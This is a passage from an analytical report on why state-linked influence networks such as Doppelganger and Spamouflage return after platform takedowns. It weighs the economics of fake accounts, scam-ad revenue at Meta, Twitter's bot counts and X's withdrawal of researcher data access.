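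Google was meanwhile blocking the campaign's domains from its news services. *TAG Bulletin*, a quarterly list of actions by Google's Threat Analysis Group, records five blocked in February 2024 (Huntley, 2024), another 66 in the third quarter of 2024 (Google, 2024) and another 47 in the first quarter of 2025 (Google, 2025). The operators evidently had little trouble registering new domains.

By late 2024 Doppelganger had changed its method on Meta's platforms. The operators ran huge numbers of ads, each an image with a few words on it, mostly aimed at Germany, France and Israel. The ads had no links, and the operators made no attempt to build an audience. Meta calls them "memes to nowhere". Leaving out links gives scanners no address to check, but it also means the ads can't send readers to a website. Meta says its automated systems usually block these ads before anyone sees them, but outsiders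 can't verify this because Meta has not published the number of accounts, ads or views in this main campaign.

In late January 2026 the daily activity suddenly stopped for more than a month. It resumed in March with the same kind of ads, now aimed at Hungary ahead of its April election. The ads accused the opposition Tisza party of making shady deals with Brussels. Meta removed the ads before the vote, which Viktor Orbán's governing party lost. In late May the operators went back to targeting France and Germany, but not Israel.

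Meta doesn't explain the pause. The campaign stopped suddenly and then changed target countries, which looks more like new instructions from a client than the effect of better defenses. Better defenses would probably have worn it down gradually. The operators may instead have been busy setting up their other campaigns.

Doppelganger was a small part of the Hungarian campaign. *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), found that campaigns linked to known Russian groups reached few people compared with disinformation from domestic actors. Other operators were better at staying online. EDMO's *Orban has been defeated but what comes next* describes a TikTok network that posted emotionally manipulative AI-generated videos. TikTok repeatedly removed the network's accounts, but new ones replaced them each time.

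A Facebook page called "Kutyakalandok" (Hungarian for "dog adventures") ran 121 political ads between 20 February and 10 April, two days before the election. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* reports that Meta, whose rules banned political ads at the time, classified all 121 as political. It removed ads individually, so the page could keep running new ones. Meta says its network takedowns are meant to replace this piecemeal approach.

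### Smaller campaigns by the same organizations

While the mass ads continued, the organizations behind Doppelganger started several smaller campaigns. Meta removed multiple clusters linked to SDA under its rules on repeat offenders. The one it described in detail had only 21 accounts and Pages and about 1,300 followers. Its operators posed as local news brands such as "Pulse Media UA" and wrote about the cost of living and fatigue with the war in Ukraine. Their ads used the same redirects and geographic filtering as in earlier years.

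ANO Dialog ran two other campaigns, which together had far more followers. The Armenian one had 51 accounts and Pages and about 20,000 followers. It promoted the Strong Armenia party and the Russian-Armenian billionaire Samvel Karapetyan. The operators also worked on TikTok and YouTube.

The other campaign had 141 accounts and Pages and about 8,900 followers. It targeted Moldova, the United States, Ukraine and several African countries. ANO Dialog ran it with a Russian public relations firm, and much of it consisted of opinion polls. The operators asked people leading questions and ran ads that presented the answers as reliable statistics. In the United States, they placed flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev on news sites that publish for a fee while running a survey on whether Americans viewed him positively, presumably to measure whether the campaign was working.

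The three networks had about 30,200 followers between them, less than a sixth as many as the pro-Russian network based in France and Spain. It's debatable whether they count as a removed network returning, since their brands and audiences were new. But SDA has worked under the same name since Meta exposed it in 2022, and Meta found that Doppelganger and an ANO Dialog network had used the same contractor.

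A third group of Russians has lasted even longer. It ran the network aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa, which had about 64,600 followers when Meta removed it. Some of the people behind it had previously been suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, the troll farm behind the 2016 accounts, which closed in 2023. Meta also found overlaps with a Russian network it had reported in August 2024, which had been linked to stunts staged in France and Germany. If the suspicions are right, some people who worked for the agency were still running inauthentic networks a decade after 2016.

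### Spamouflage

Graphika has tracked Spamouflage since 2019. Google, which calls it Dragonbridge, considers it the most prolific influence operation it tracks. Its accounts mostly post low-quality filler with no political message, and only a small fraction of them promote pro-Chinese views. Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022* describes the operators' main audience at that time as Chinese speakers.

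YouTube has the longest record of removals. Every month, Google's bulletins list channels closed in an "ongoing investigation" into one unnamed network linked to China, almost certainly Spamouflage, which Google calls Dragonbridge elsewhere. For the first quarter of 2024, the bulletin lists 9,713 of these channels and 588 blogs, or 10,301 in all. Google separately reported disrupting over 10,000 instances of Dragonbridge activity that quarter.

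| Period | YouTube channels closed | Share with no subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 56,771 | Nearly 60% |
| 2023 | Over 57,000 | 80% |
| First half of 2024 | 16,559 | – |
| First half of 2025 | 23,611 | – |
| First half of 2026 | 15,125 | – |

The 2022 row comes from SoS-VO's *Google*, a summary on a cybersecurity research site. The 2023 row comes from a Google post quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Says It Continues to Monitor an Ineffective Chinese Propaganda Network*. The other rows are totals of the monthly entries in Google's bulletins, through the one after *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026). The bulletins don't give subscriber numbers.

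The operators have replaced their channels for as long as Google has been closing them, though the number closed varies widely by quarter. Google closed 6,846 channels in the second quarter of 2024 and 19,340 in the third, but its totals for the first three quarters of the year were almost the same in 2024 (35,899) and 2025 (35,125). In the first half of 2026, it closed channels at roughly half the rate of 2022 and 2023. Google's lifetime total for the operation has risen from about 101,000 accounts at the end of 2022 to more than 250,000.

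Meta removed parts of the operation from Facebook over several years before it understood that they were connected. In 2022 it found a cluster of fake accounts targeting a human rights group. The accounts posted the same odd headlines, spelling mistakes and apparent machine translations as clusters it had removed earlier, and at similar times. In August 2023 Meta announced that the clusters were all one operation, which it had linked to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. These people worked in different parts of China but shared internet infrastructure and received central instructions about what to post. WQCS (2023), a public radio station, reported that Meta removed more than 8,600 accounts, Pages and groups.

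Spamouflage was still active on other platforms a year later. In July 2024, DFRLab's *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024) described X accounts whose methods matched Spamouflage's. The operators had moved from reposting praise of China to looking for arguments that already divided Americans. That September, Klepper's *China-linked 'Spamouflage' network of fake social media users mimics Americans* (2024) described personas such as "Harlan", who claimed to be a New Yorker.

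Spamouflage was also back on Facebook in 2026, if it had ever left:

- In April, DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) found it interfering in the vote for the 45-seat parliament of the Tibetan government-in-exile in India.
- Later that month, Fulde-Hardy (2026), in *#PuppetMaster*, a Graphika report, described 47 YouTube channels and several accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and other platforms that shared a video about Donald Trump and the Iran war.
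- From 25 June, 62 accounts on Facebook, YouTube, Tumblr and Parler attacked a Chilean police operation against copper smugglers that had implicated Chinese buyers. Turner (2026), in *Ore Else*, also from Graphika, found that they made unfounded accusations of misconduct against six journalists, five of whom had covered the case.
- In June and July, accounts on Facebook and X spread altered flyers for events critical of the Chinese government. Fulde-Hardy (2026), in *Save the Date for Spamouflage*, had not seen the operation do this before.

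None of the twelve networks in Meta's August 2026 report was Chinese, although Meta says it aims to report comprehensively on the coordinated networks it disrupts. Meta may have been removing returning Spamouflage accounts without counting them as a new network. Graphika's findings show that some of these accounts were on Meta's platforms.

There is no comparable yearly series for X. The 200,000 accounts whose removal X announced in August 2026 would be by far the largest removal of Chinese accounts in recent years, but Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) describes them only as a suspected Chinese bot farm. It is unclear whether they belong to Spamouflage.

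### Why networks return

Operators can return quickly because they can buy accounts that other people have made. Graphika traced some of the Facebook accounts that Spamouflage used in April 2026 to an account seller. Fifteen accounts had commented on the operation's posts, and three of them had pictures with the logo of "Salva Store" and a link to a Telegram channel. That channel was connected to five others and to websites that sold Facebook accounts, Instagram accounts and the accounts businesses use to manage ads. Graphika concluded with high confidence that the sellers were in Bangladesh. They probably did not care about the politics of the posts, and removing the accounts did not put them out of business.

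Sellers can also stockpile accounts long before anyone needs them. The largest known example is the 575,000 dormant accounts that Meta disabled in Pakistan. Meta links these accounts to fraud, and there is no evidence that an influence operation ever bought any of them, but such a seller has no particular reason to turn away a political customer.

Some influence operations keep accounts or Pages in reserve. The Russian network aimed at Hungary created Pages months in advance and filled some of them with ordinary news. Shortly before the campaign began, the operators renamed the Pages all at once. The Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan kept spare accounts so that its news brands could survive removals. Such reserves may survive a takedown of the active accounts if nothing yet connects them to the rest of the network.

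Companies can also return under a new name, but the evidence for this comes mostly from the spyware industry. Meta reports that spyware firms reappeared under new names and subsidiaries after governments sanctioned them or other companies sued them. SDA did not need a new name. It operates from Russia, where a ban by an American company has no legal force, so it lost little beyond its accounts when it was exposed.

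### What a takedown costs the operators

At the prices the NATO center found in 2025, 10,000 ready-made X accounts cost €130 (€0.013 each), and the same number of VKontakte accounts cost €7,150. X removed 82 percent of the accounts in the center's experiment within five weeks. At that rate, an operator who wanted to keep 10,000 accounts running on X would have to buy 8,200 new ones every five weeks, for about €107 each time, or roughly €1,100 a year.

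For Facebook, the only comparable price is for verifying an account by text message, about 8 cents in the Cambridge index. At that price, verifying 10,000 accounts would cost $800, and the whole stock in Pakistan about $46,000. These figures exclude the work of writing the scripts and any accounts that Facebook blocks at sign-up.

An audience costs much more than new accounts. The table compares the price of new accounts with what three networks in Meta's August 2026 report had spent on ads before Meta removed them.

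| What the operators lose | Rough replacement cost |
|---|---|
| 10,000 X accounts | €130 |
| 10,000 VKontakte accounts | €7,150 |
| Network aimed at Hungary, 15,200 followers | $1,400 in ads |
| Network based in France and Spain, 189,600 followers | $21,400 in ads |
| Network with suspected Internet Research Agency links, 64,600 followers | $27,600 in ads |

The ad spending was 9 to 43 cents per follower. These figures are rough because the money also bought views, some people probably followed without seeing an ad, and other followers may have been fake. The figures also exclude wages and the months it takes to build a following. Even so, replacing the 38 accounts and Pages of the network in France and Spain would cost well over a hundred times as much as replacing 10,000 accounts on X.

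Older accounts are harder to replace than new ones, but they can also be bought. DFRLab found that vendors sell older accounts because buyers value them more. One account in its 2024 investigation, @nbsdemo, dated from 2011 and had once reposted technology news. In April 2024 it suddenly started posting again, this time Chinese propaganda. Sellers can't supply other people's trust in a particular persona, which is what the operators of the 10Votes network lost among real campaigners when Twitter removed it in 2022.

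This creates a trade-off for the companies, which are proudest of catching networks before they build an audience. Early removal is best for users because few of them see the posts, but the operators lose little more than the price of the accounts, so they have good reason to try again. The late-2024 version of Doppelganger is an extreme case, because it has no audience and its operators lose almost nothing when it is removed.

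### Whether steady pressure lowers quality and reach

The companies reply that a network's return matters less if the network is weaker each time. Meta argues that constant pressure forces operators to keep changing their methods, which lowers the quality and reach of their campaigns.

The best supporting figures come from YouTube. Google closed about the same number of Spamouflage channels in 2022 and 2023, but the share with no subscribers rose from nearly 60 percent to 80 percent. The number of closed channels with at least one subscriber therefore fell from about 23,000 to about 11,400. One would expect this if Google was closing channels sooner. The operators might also have switched to more disposable channels, but those would be of lower quality too. The main weakness of these figures is that they cover only channels Google found, and channels it missed would have had more time to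 gain subscribers.

The number of closures is harder to interpret. Google also tracks a pro-Russian campaign that it links to an unnamed Russian consulting firm. It closed 15,736 of the campaign's YouTube channels in the third quarter of 2024 and 1,192 in the second quarter of 2026. The firm may have given up on YouTube after losing so many channels or may have lost a client, or Google may be finding fewer of its channels.

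Meta gives no before-and-after figures for Doppelganger. The campaign's move from cloned newspapers to captioned pictures without links was clearly a loss of quality, and Meta's explanation for it is plausible. But the newer campaigns by SDA and ANO Dialog don't fit the pattern of decline. They had invented personas, local brands and polls, and Meta itself describes their targeting as more flexible and their material as more varied than Doppelganger's. Pressure seems to have made the original campaign cruder while encouraging the people behind it to try better ones elsewhere. The newer campaigns had small followings when Meta removed them, which partly supports its claim about reach.

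The pressure also varies from one platform to another. An operator who finds Facebook difficult can put more effort into X or Telegram, in which case the fall in its Facebook reach would overstate the fall in its total reach. Nobody has published figures that track the reach of any of these operations across platforms from year to year.

Reach may also be the wrong measure for Spamouflage's newer tactics. The accounts that smeared Chilean journalists could do harm without gaining any subscribers, provided the journalists or their editors saw the accusations. Similarly, a flyer with the wrong details for a protest only has to mislead the people planning to go.

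## When finding fake accounts pays and when it costs

Operators can replace fake accounts for a few cents, so a platform that wants to keep them out has to pay for the work year after year. In her slides for California legislators, Zhang gave an economic explanation of why Facebook often didn't. She argued that the damage falls mostly on other people, which economists call an externality, and that the company itself suffers only bad publicity. Only the platform understands the problem, so users, employees and governments lack the information to make good decisions about it. Fake accounts also work best when nobody notices them, so the most effective ones cause the least embarrassment. Zhang compared Facebook to the tobacco company Philip Morris, which nobody expects to solve tobacco addiction.

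This would explain why a company might work hard against some fake accounts and leave others alone, even if no manager decided to protect a dictator. But the argument leaves out several things the company cares about, including its advertisers and its relations with governments.

### A balance for one network

Suppose a company has found a fake network and has to decide whether to remove it. It gains something if advertisers trust its audience more (T) and if users find the site pleasanter (U). It also avoids the risk that a journalist or researcher finds the network first. That is worth p × C, where p is the chance of exposure if the network stays up and C is what exposure would cost the company. Against this, the company may lose user numbers (N), ad revenue (R), a government's goodwill (G) and staff time (S). Removal pays if

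T + U + p × C > N + R + G + S

The table shows this calculation for two networks. All the numbers are invented, and those in the table are in thousands of dollars. The spam farm runs 200,000 accounts that sell likes and post links to dubious shops. The troll farm runs 500 accounts for the ruling party of a country where the platform has an office and hopes to grow.

| | Spam farm | Ruling party's troll farm |
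|---|---|---|
| Advertiser trust | +300 | +5 |
| User experience | +200 | +10 |
| Chance of exposure × its cost | 20% × 500 = +100 | 5% × 2,000 = +100 |
| User counts | −150 | 0 |
| Ad revenue | −20 | −5 |
| Friction with a government | 0 | −250 |
| Staff time | −30 | −60 |
| Net result of removal | +400 | −200 |

The company would remove the spam farm even if it were certain that no outsider would ever notice it, because removal would still leave the company $300,000 better off. It would leave the troll farm alone unless the chance of exposure were above 15 percent. If a reporter rings the press office and the chance rises to 50 percent, removing the troll farm leaves the company $700,000 better off, even though the farm's behavior hasn't changed. In these terms, when Zhang regularly warned colleagues that outsiders were bound to notice a network, she was trying to raise their estimate of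 the chance of exposure.

The calculation doesn't include the harm to the people the troll farm attacks, so the company's decision would be the same even if that harm were $5 million.

The result for the troll farm depends mostly on the $250,000 cost of friction with the government. In a small market, where that cost might be $20,000, removing the same network would gain the platform $30,000. The real values are unknown, and probably nobody at any platform has written them all down for one network, but there is evidence of how large some of them can be.

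### Twitter's 2018 purge

Twitter's experience in 2018 suggests that removing fake accounts can lower a platform's market value. The company suspended nearly 70 million accounts in May and June, as many as a million a day. Its shares fell nearly 9 percent in midday trading on 9 July, erasing $3.1 billion in market value, after it confirmed a Washington Post report on the suspensions (Shen 2018, *Twitter Sheds $3.1 Billion After Suspending Millions of Questionable Accounts*). An analyst at the research firm CFRA downgraded the shares from "Hold" to "Sell" and wondered about the effect on pricing and revenue.

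On 27 July 2018, Twitter's shares fell by more than 20 percent, their worst day since February 2014 (Fox Business, *Twitter plunges as company moves to purge fake accounts*). Fortune's *Twitter Shares Plunge as Company Predicts Decline in Users* (2018) reported that monthly users had fallen by 1 million in the second quarter, to 335 million, and that Twitter expected another fall. The company also said it would put work on suspicious accounts and abuse ahead of projects that could attract more users (Dave, 2018, *Twitter to prioritize fixing platform over user growth, shares plunge*). The shares fell even though quarterly revenue was $711 million, above the $692.2 million that analysts had expected.

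Twitter had suspended about 70 accounts for each monthly active user it lost. New users may have hidden some of the loss, and Twitter expected to lose several million more users in the next quarter. Even so, most of the suspended accounts can't have been counted as monthly active users. The suspensions did no visible damage to revenue, but investors reacted as though Twitter had lost real customers.

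Part of the reaction on 27 July had other causes. Facebook had lost about $120 billion in market value the day before, after disappointing results, so investors were already worried about growth at social media companies. Twitter also blamed some of its lost users on Europe's new privacy law. The fall on 9 July is better evidence of the purge's effect, because it came straight after the news.

So a mass removal can be expensive even if the accounts are worthless. But investors would never notice the loss of 500 accounts, and Zhang herself doubted that Facebook had kept the Honduran president's fake supporters to increase its numbers. Concern about user counts may have made companies slow to purge bots, but it is a poor explanation for why they were slow to act against political networks.

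Twitter also went ahead with the purge, and after its shares first fell, announced that it would continue. A company that cared only about next quarter's share price would not have done that.

### How Twitter counted its users

By 2022 Twitter was reporting "monetizable daily active users" (mDAU), roughly the daily users it can show ads to. It said that no more than 5 percent of them were fake or spam accounts. Zatko, the former head of security, claimed that this measure could hide the true number of bots and that executives could earn bonuses of up to $10 million for increasing user numbers. Bove (2022) quotes his conclusion that executives "had no appetite to properly measure the prevalence of bots" in *Twitter whistleblower has just handed Elon Musk major ammunition*.

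An invented example shows how the measure could mislead. Suppose 250 million accounts are active on a given day. Twitter recognizes 50 million of them as automated, lets them stay and leaves them out of its mDAU. The remaining 200 million include 10 million fakes that it has missed, so it can truthfully report that 5 percent of its mDAU are fake. But 60 million of the 250 million active accounts, or 24 percent, are automated or fake, and real users may come across posts from any of them.

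An executive whose bonus depends on mDAU would gain nothing by removing the 50 million accounts that the count already leaves out, and would lose money by finding the 10 million that it wrongly includes. In his complaint, Zatko called the result "deliberate ignorance", according to WHYY's *A former employee accuses Twitter of big security lapses* (2022). Twitter replied that the complaint was opportunistic and "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies", and that it had fired him for poor performance.

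Zatko's description of the incentive is believable, but it does not prove that anyone acted on it. He gave more direct evidence in *Questions for the Record* (Zatko, 2022), his written answers to US senators, where he said that Twitter investigated problems "primarily only after they had become a publicly known issue" and had attracted bad press. The question was about criminals who offered to sell access to Twitter's internal systems, not about coordinated networks, but he similarly described Twitter's work on disinformation as mostly reactive and centered on English.

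### The bot count goes to court

Elon Musk had agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion when he tweeted on 13 May 2022 that the deal was "temporarily on hold" while he looked into the number of fake accounts. He then tried to withdraw, arguing that the 5 percent figure Twitter disclosed to regulators was far too low. Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase and called his complaints about bots a pretext. Musk gave in shortly before the trial and paid the original price.

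The dispute returned to court in March 2026, when shareholders who had sold during those months accused Musk of driving the price down on purpose. At one point the shares had fallen below $33, about 40 percent less than he had agreed to pay. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Elon Musk misled investors during Twitter purchase* (2026) reports that jurors found him liable for two tweets but cleared him of a deliberate scheme to defraud. They also cleared him over podcast remarks, which they considered opinion. The shareholders' lawyers put the damages at about $2.1 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Misled Twitter Investors Before 2022 Buyout, Jury Says* reports that Musk's side expects to win on appeal.

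Much of the testimony was about bots, and Musk said under oath that Twitter's management had lied about them. But the jury had to decide whether Musk had misled investors, so its verdict doesn't establish how many bots there were.

The case shows why a company might prefer not to improve its estimate. If it has told investors that fewer than 5 percent of its users are fake and a better method then finds 10 percent, the old figure looks false, and anyone with a grievance can cite the difference in court. Meta took this risk when it changed its method in late 2025.

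When Musk took Twitter private in October 2022, the company no longer had a public share price that a purge could hurt. If that risk had been limiting removals, they should have increased afterward. X did remove a larger share of bought engagement in the NATO center's 2025 test than Twitter had in 2020. But Facebook and YouTube also improved between those two tests, and their owners were publicly traded throughout.

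### Ads from a sanctioned company

In 2024 two news outlets, Süddeutsche Zeitung and Delfi Estonia, obtained thousands of leaked files from SDA, the Russian company behind Doppelganger. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) used the files to estimate how much Meta earned from the campaign.

The leak included 480 screenshots of Facebook's Ads Manager, where advertisers see what their ads cost and how they perform. The screenshots from May to July 2022 showed at least 15.2 million views, 74,000 clicks and $48,000 in payments to Meta. On average, SDA paid $3.22 to reach a thousand accounts. The researchers collected over 8,000 later Doppelganger ads from Meta's public Ad Library, which shows how many accounts in the EU an ad reached but not its exact price. They assumed the 2022 price still applied, so an ad that reached 50,000 accounts would have cost about $161.

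The table shows their estimates for the period after the EU sanctioned SDA in July 2023. The monthly averages are calculated from them.

| Period | Estimated payments to Meta | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 17 August to September 2023 | $35,381 | $23,600 |
| October to December 2023 | $78,373 | $26,100 |
| January to March 2024 | $87,173 | $29,100 |
| April to July 2024 | $129,689 | $32,400 |

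Payments rose throughout, including after the US sanctioned SDA on 20 March 2024. Meta received about $138,000 after that date.

The study's totals don't fully agree. The summary gives about $338,000, while the body gives $330,616 for August 2023 to October 2024. The quarterly figures add up to $330,616 but stop in July 2024, so the estimate probably covers about a year. The number of clicks is 123,000 in one place and 192,000 in another. The real payments were probably higher than either dollar total, because the researchers looked at only four countries and could count only the ads they found.

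Even if the true figure were ten times as large, it would have been a negligible part of Meta's revenue. Meta took in $164.5 billion in 2024, or roughly $330,616 every minute. It is very unlikely that anyone at Meta kept these ads for the income, especially since dealing with a sanctioned company can bring legal penalties.

A weak review process explains the ads better. Bouchaud and colleagues matched 76 cartoons from SDA's files to 360 ads on Meta's platforms. On 14 November 2023, SDA's artists drew one that shows German taxpayers throwing money into a Ukrainian grave. It appeared in an ad three days later, and Meta approved 34 more copies over the weekend. EU law requires platforms to show who paid for an ad, but Meta relied on what advertisers declared and accepted entries such as "." and "Fake". Doppelganger's operators used randomly generated names, some with titles such as "Prof.".

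Meta did stop some of the ads. The notes of an SDA meeting in June 2024 record that political advertising on Facebook had become impossible in Germany, though there were still "loopholes" in France, Italy and Poland. The staff also discussed the switch to images without links. These private complaints are good evidence that Meta's enforcement was hurting the operators. They also show that the enforcement was uneven, though the notes contain no explanation of why Germany was different.

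The files also suggest that the exposure of Doppelganger, though embarrassing for Meta, may have helped SDA keep its client. SDA's staff collected foreign press coverage of the campaign for a report that showed off the agency's work. In another document, they used Meta's figures on misinformation in Europe and the output of fact-checkers to argue that the campaign was succeeding in France and Germany, and recommended expanding in Italy and Spain.

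Some deceptive advertisers bring Meta more money. ProPublica described networks that controlled more than 340 Facebook pages, some of which posed as government bodies, and ran over 160,000 ads on US elections and social issues. Together they had spent just over $25 million, making them the 11th-largest advertiser on those topics in Meta's history. That is about 75 times what SDA is thought to have paid Meta after the EU sanctions, but a tiny part of Meta's income.

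### Meta's documents on scam ads

Deceptive accounts bring in large advertising revenue when they run scams. From November 2025, Reuters published reports based on internal Meta documents, collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive," saying it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower number but would not disclose it.

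According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95 percent certain of fraud. Suspicious advertisers below that threshold paid more for their ads, which reduced the number of scam ads while recovering some of the lost income. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of total revenue, or about $135 million. Another document compared the risk of fines with the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from scam ads with a higher legal risk, and concluded that this income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement.

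Stone said that the 0.15 percent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that tests of the higher prices showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. In 2026 Meta argued more broadly that fighting scams is good for its business, in an interview Gleicher gave to a Polish financial site (Money.pl's *Meta tłumaczy się ze scamu* (2026)). Meta also denied that it had limited spending on enforcement.

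Meta's argument is partly right, since its own interest did lead it to act against some scams. In 2022 staff concentrated on scammers who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because these upset public figures and advertisers and so threatened revenue. But Meta classed scam ads in general as a "low severity" problem. According to an internal memo cited by Rijo (2026) in *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC*, users distrusted Meta but kept logging in. If that is right, Meta gains little from a better user experience, at least in the short run.

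Meta's dealings with Chinese advertisers are the best example of a platform putting revenue ahead of enforcement. Chinese companies spent over $18 billion on its ads in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19 percent of that was for scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of the year. At 2024's level of spending, a cut of that size would cost Meta roughly $1.8 billion a year. After what one document called a "pivot" in strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16 percent.

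Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. But in May 2025, when an employee asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese agencies behind a surge of banned ads, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". According to Indicator, a publication on online deception, an earlier internal study found that nearly 30 percent of sampled ads from Chinese clients broke at least one of Facebook's rules.

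Meta also found a way to lower p, the risk of exposure, without removing most of the scams. Japanese regulators were searching its Ad Library to judge how well it was dealing with scams, so staff worked out which keywords the regulators were likely to use, ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads that came up. Staff described the aim as making the ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied, correctly, that the deleted ads disappeared from Meta's platforms as well as from the library. But staff deleted the ads that regulators could easily find first, so the library gave regulators too good an impression of the rest.

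### What the scam documents say about influence networks

None of the documents that Reuters described is about influence operations, and there are good reasons not to assume that Meta treated these operations the way it treated scams. Different specialists handle the two, and scammers spend billions of dollars on ads, while most of the networks in Meta's threat reports spend a few thousand or nothing. Over six months, the 0.15 percent limit would have allowed Meta to give up about 400 times what SDA paid it.

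It should also be easier to get a company to act on scams, because the victims know they have lost money and many complain. A Togolese voter who has read a page run from Tunis usually has no idea that anything is wrong. Yet Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of the roughly 100,000 valid reports of scam messages that users made each week. This makes it more plausible that reports of fake political accounts fared no better.

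Identity checks on advertisers would help with both problems. A customer needed little more than an account, a name and a date of birth to buy most ads on Facebook. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 percent, and it decided to verify them only where the law required. Verification would also have made SDA's work much harder. Meta had required identity documents for political ads in the US since 2018, in response to the Russian ads of 2016, and it had a similar process in Europe. SDA avoided the process by not declaring that its ads were political.

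| Amount | US dollars | Share of Meta's 2024 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SDA's ads after the EU sanctions | 0.33 million | 0.0002% |
| Deceptive political ad networks, lifetime spending | 25 million | 0.02% |
| Limit on revenue lost to vetting, first half of 2025 | 135 million | 0.08% |
| Cost of verifying every advertiser | 2 billion | 1.2% |
| Yearly revenue at risk from verification, at most | 7.9 billion | 4.8% |

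The scam documents show why a company can be sincere about taking down influence networks and still refuse to close the route by which their operators return. The income from a particular network is trivial, and the company loses nothing by removing it once it knows about it. The general control that would have kept the network out costs billions, because it would also block many other customers.

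In 2024 Taiwan's government threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit there, so the company complied quickly. Zatko, speaking of privacy and data security, likewise said that one-time fines barely mattered to Twitter but penalties that kept reducing growth or revenue did. Verification cut scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29 percent in Meta's own tests, but much of the revenue returned because Meta's systems showed the blocked ads to people in other countries instead. The European Commission has since reached a preliminary finding that Meta's handling of scam ads breaks EU law (Smalley 2026, *European Commission*).

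Cost alone does not determine whether a platform verifies its advertisers. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified over 90 percent of them. Google also earns most of its money from advertising, so its financial trade-off can't have been very different from Meta's. Its managers may have put a higher value on advertisers' trust, or on staying ahead of regulators.

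### Payments and paid ticks on X

X has two schemes that could give fake accounts a direct commercial value. It sells the blue tick that Twitter used to give to accounts whose identity it had checked, at a price Musk set at $8 a month in 2022, so it earns money from a bot with a tick. Since 2023 it has also paid some subscribers according to how much attention their posts get, so a person who buys engagement might earn some of the money back.

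The price of ticks also works against large networks. Ticks for 10,000 accounts would cost $80,000 a month, while the accounts have a one-time cost of about €130. In 2024 X said it would base its payments on engagement from other paying subscribers, which should make cheap bought likes worthless to anyone hoping to be paid for them. This change does less to stop paying users who agree to reply to one another's posts.

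There is little good evidence on how much of this money rewards fake engagement. X removed more bought engagement than any other platform in the NATO center's 2025 test, but this is only weak evidence that the payments haven't made it tolerant of fakes. The accounts in the test were almost certainly too cheap to have had ticks, and X may treat bots that pay differently.

### Which networks a company removes unprompted

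Even without journalists' reports, a company has its own reasons to remove crude spam that annoys users and impersonators who upset advertisers or celebrities. X's high removal rate for crude Chinese-language spam fits this, although crude accounts are also the easiest to find.

Outside pressure matters most for small political networks that bother few users, especially if they belong to a government that can make trouble for the company. The cases of Honduras and the Indian member of parliament fit this description fairly well. Outside pressure also matters for general controls such as advertiser verification, where the company would lose legitimate-looking customers along with the fakes. SDA's ads fall into this second group, even though Meta had good reason to want SDA gone.

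The balance fails to explain several cases, however. It predicts that platforms will pursue engagement sellers, who cheat advertisers by inflating audiences. Yet TikTok and Instagram left most of the sellers' accounts in place in the NATO center's 2025 test. Perhaps bought likes hurt a platform's business less than expected, since they also make it look busier. Or the accounts may be hard to tell from real ones, though TikTok easily recognized the fake activity on the posts that researchers showed it.

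It also doesn't explain why Meta spends so much effort on obscure networks. The company's August 2026 report covers networks with 400 and 500 followers, and removing them can't have earned it anything. Most of Facebook's early takedowns also began with an internal lead. Most likely, the scandal over 2016 persuaded Facebook to pay for a permanent team of investigators. With that team in place, one more small case costs very little, and regular reports reassure governments and the press. On this view, Meta still funds the work for the publicity but doesn't choose each case for that reason.

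The Azerbaijan case is harder to explain with money. Azerbaijan is a small market, so the case looks more like the troll farm with $20,000 in costs from government friction than the one with $250,000, and removing the network should have been profitable. But that only leads to a removal if someone at the company weighs the gains against the losses, and no team accepted that job for Azerbaijan.

For Kashmir, the balance of incentives gives the wrong prediction in the opposite direction. With so much friction and no reporter threatening to publish, those incentives would have led Facebook to leave the network up indefinitely, but Facebook eventually removed it.

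## What changed when outside scrutiny and legal duties changed

If the risk of exposure and the threat of penalties influence which awkward networks a company removes, a change in either should affect its removals. Both have changed since 2022. X, as Twitter became in 2023, cut off most of the ways outsiders could check its work, and several organizations that did the checking shrank or closed. The European Union also gave the largest platforms their first legal duties on manipulation. The effect of each change is hard to isolate because X changed its owner, staff and business model at about the same time, and the European rules apply to X too.

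### X stops sharing

DiResta points out that Twitter gave its research consortium the six midterm datasets on 26 October 2022, the day before Musk bought the company. The consortium received nothing more. Within weeks Musk had dismissed about half the staff, and in 2023 X ended free access to its data, including a program that had let approved academics collect up to 10 million posts a month.

X's cheapest paid option useful for large studies cost $5,000 a month and, at launch, allowed about a million posts a month. Eady and colleagues collected 1.2 billion posts for their study of the 2016 election. Collecting that many at that price and limit would have cost about $6 million and taken about a hundred years. Even researchers who paid couldn't get posts from accounts that X had already removed, which the consortium had supplied.

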